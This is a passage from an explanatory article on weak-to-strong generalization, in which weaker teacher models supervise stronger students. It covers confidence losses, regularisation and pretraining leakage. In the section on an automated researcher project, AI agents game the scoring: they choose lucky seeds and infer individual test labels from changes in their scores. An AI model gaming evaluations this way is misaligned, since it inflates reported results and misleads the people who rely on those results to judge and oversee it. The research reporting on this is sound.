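average of f₁² − average of f₂² − 2·(average of f*·(f₁ − f₂))

Only the last average depends on the true labels. A few reliable labels may therefore be enough to choose between two saved versions of a student model, even if they are far too few to train on. If the versions are compared by accuracy, only the inputs on which they disagree need true labels.

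### Rewarding the student's own confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried to prevent copying by changing the labels during training. Their auxiliary confidence loss replaces the teacher's probability for "yes" with the target

(1 − α)·(teacher's probability) + α·(student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1)

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.9. The student's 0.9 rounds to 1, so with α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The student therefore trains towards "yes", although the teacher leaned towards "no". The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training. The rounding threshold is set so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which requires knowing that the two answers are equally common.

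With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly lowered the PGR of smaller students. For large gaps between teacher and student, it reduced the benefit of stopping on true labels rather than weak ones from 15 points to about 5. The loss therefore provides some of the benefit of a better stopping time. But its largest gain, about 55 points, is well above what stopping on true labels added to ordinary training, so it must also help in another way.

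Student–teacher agreement, the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, gives some idea of how much the student copies the teacher's errors. Under ordinary training, agreement was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of those errors. For example, suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the teacher gets 60 right, the student gets 70 right, and they agree on 80. Both are then right on 55 and wrong on 25, so the student has repeated 25 of the teacher's 40 errors, corrected the other 15 and added 5 of its own. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly by reducing the number of repeated errors.

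In the theory of *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the more the student disagrees with its teacher, the more it improves on the teacher. Li and Cai's formulas show that disagreement can be a misleading sign of improvement when the student's features cannot represent the whole true rule. Part of the disagreement is then the student's own error, so the student can disagree a lot and still be worse than the teacher.

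Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited fine-tuning data. They tested this by adding the teacher's answer to every prompt, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The gain therefore depends heavily on how hard the errors are to copy. This is a problem for the analogy with human supervision, because a model trained on human text may easily predict human errors.

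EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the basic experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues also saw little effect for models of about this size, so this is not a clear failure to replicate.

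Removing wrong labels is another possible remedy. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that filtering alone can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so the student generalises poorly to hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and it reached a PGR of up to 100% for some models on two mathematics benchmarks.

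### Penalties, adapters and frozen features

Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or dropout, although ordinary regularisation ought to help if the student's problem is that it fits the teacher's labels too closely. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) did not help at any rank they tried, and neither did training a new output layer before the rest of the network or averaging the weights over training. They describe these experiments as preliminary, give no figures and warn that better tuning might change the results.

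These were also weak tests of whether staying close to the pretrained model helps, since neither weight decay nor an adapter limits how far the weights move from it. The methods that Burns and colleagues list do not include the theoretically recommended penalty on distance from the pretrained weights.

A stricter limit is to freeze the student's features and train only a simple classifier on them. EleutherAI tried two such classifiers, using the teacher's labels. One was logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights, and the other took a vote among the 50 most similar examples. Both did worse than fine-tuning on many datasets, though they occasionally did better. The logistic regression worked best with a penalty of about 0.01, "when it works at all". Using more neighbours, which regularises more strongly, lowered performance on most datasets.

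Fixed features may be too restrictive because fine-tuning on weak labels improves the features. Burns and colleagues measured this on a subset of the language questions. A linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72% on the original pretrained features and 78% on the features of a student fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. This second classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. The teacher's errors had apparently harmed the student's output more than its features, so retraining the last layer might be the best use of a small number of true labels.

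### Methods chosen by their true scores

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. AI agents then searched for new methods for five days and reached 97%.

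One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 68%, limits how much the student learns from doubtful labels. The student trains for two epochs on the half of the examples that the teacher labels most confidently, then for three epochs on all the examples with half the step size. Because the method changes both the data and the step size, its success does not show which of the two matters.

The agents never saw the true labels directly, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents picked random seeds that happened to score well, and some worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. The agents therefore reached 97% with the same kind of information that early stopping uses when it is based on true labels.

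The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks after retuning. Another of the agents' methods had reached 78%, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on a much larger production model, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's own judgements well enough.

### How the results compare with the theory

The theorems on fixed features show that a student that trains long enough on enough labels becomes a copy of its teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a simple example in which a text classifier exactly fits the labels from a few coarse rules and learns nothing beyond them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) simulates a small nonlinear student, whose accuracy often fell after an early peak and settled at or below the teacher's level.

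The language-model results match the first half of this pattern. Accuracy peaked and then fell when the gap between student and teacher was large, but most students were still better than their teachers at the end of training. The runs lasted at most five epochs on limited data, so it is unknown whether accuracy would have fallen to the teacher's level with longer training.

No one has directly tested Moniri and Hassani's ridge condition on language models. It implies that a stronger penalty helps an ordinary ridge student only if the teacher's penalty was too weak. The failure of stronger weight decay to help would fit this condition if the teachers were already well regularised, but it would equally fit the simpler explanation that weight decay does very little in fine-tuning. A direct test would vary both the teacher's and the student's regularisation.

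The quadratic limit is no easier to check, because it concerns squared error and these experiments report accuracy or similar measures. For a teacher with a squared error of 0.5, the limit implies a student error of at least about 0.19, or a PGR of at most about 62% if the ceiling is perfect. A PGR of 80% or 97% in accuracy does not violate this, since a student can have a large squared error and still give the right answers. The theorem also does not cover students that start from pretrained models, or those trained with the confidence loss, which pushes predictions away from the teacher's labels and towards certainty. The PGR of 10% on reward modelling is probably too low for this limit to be the main obstacle.

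### What the student already knew

The most serious confound is that the student may have known the task before it saw the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. The pretraining data very probably contained simple science questions like those in one of their datasets, and it did include chess games between players who were at least fairly strong. For the largest models, showing five solved examples in the prompt was competitive with fine-tuning on many language tasks.

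In chess, some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning. Comparing a student only with its teacher can miss this, because the student can have a positive PGR even though training on the teacher's labels made it worse.

A student's prior knowledge can also combine with its teacher's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates whether differences in what the two models know can explain how a student with 60% accuracy reaches 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 12% of questions, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The experiments covered 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, and Li and Cai cite them as evidence that gains depend on how well teacher and student complement each other, as well as on the teacher's accuracy. This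 resembles the earlier example of a pretrained student that knew one half of the true rule and learned the other half from its teacher.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the amount of pretraining by using hundreds of checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, as students. Students began to beat their teachers only at later checkpoints, after a fairly sharp transition. Success also correlated with how clearly the model's internal activations represented the relevant concepts.

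Their theory gives a possible reason. The student has to find one direction in a d-dimensional space, and a random start has a correlation of only about 1/√d with it. A student that starts at random learns almost nothing, even from true labels, if the task is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to d. A student that pretraining has placed close enough to the right direction improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias. Yao and colleagues accept that students without pretraining can beat their teachers in other models, such as the wide random networks of Medvedev and colleagues. The experiment with saved versions does not separate the effect of better features from that of prior knowledge of the answers, because both increase during pretraining.

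An image experiment by Burns and colleagues comes closer to separating them. The students were linear classifiers on features that a network had learned from unlabelled images. The teacher, an AlexNet, classified 56.6% of ImageNet images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7% (a PGR of 58%), and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of 42%). Neither student had seen class labels in pretraining, so good features alone can be enough for a student to beat its teacher.
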